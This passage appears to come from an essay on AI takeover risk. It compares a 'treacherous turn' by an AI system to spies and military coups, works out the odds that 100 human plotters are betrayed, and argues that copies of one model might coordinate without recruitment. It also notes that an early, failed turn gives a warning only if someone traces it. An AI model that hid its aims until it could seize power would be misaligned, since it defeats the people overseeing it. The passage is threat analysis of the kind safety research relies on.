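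A spy also has little reason to wait for one decisive blow, because waiting does not make him stronger than his employer. A military coup is a closer parallel to the treacherous turn, since officers may obey orders until the day they seize power. But the plotters first have to recruit one another. If each of 100 plotters has an independent 1% chance of informing the government, the chance that at least one does is

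> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Copies of one model with the same goal might not need to recruit or even contact one another.

The main reason to doubt a sudden turn by an AI system is that the system would have to judge its own strength correctly. If it overestimated its strength, it would act too early and alert people while they could still respond. This mistake could happen in any of several generations of models. But a warning helps only if somebody traces it to its source. Moscow protested about Hanssen's approach in 1993, and the FBI failed to trace it to him.
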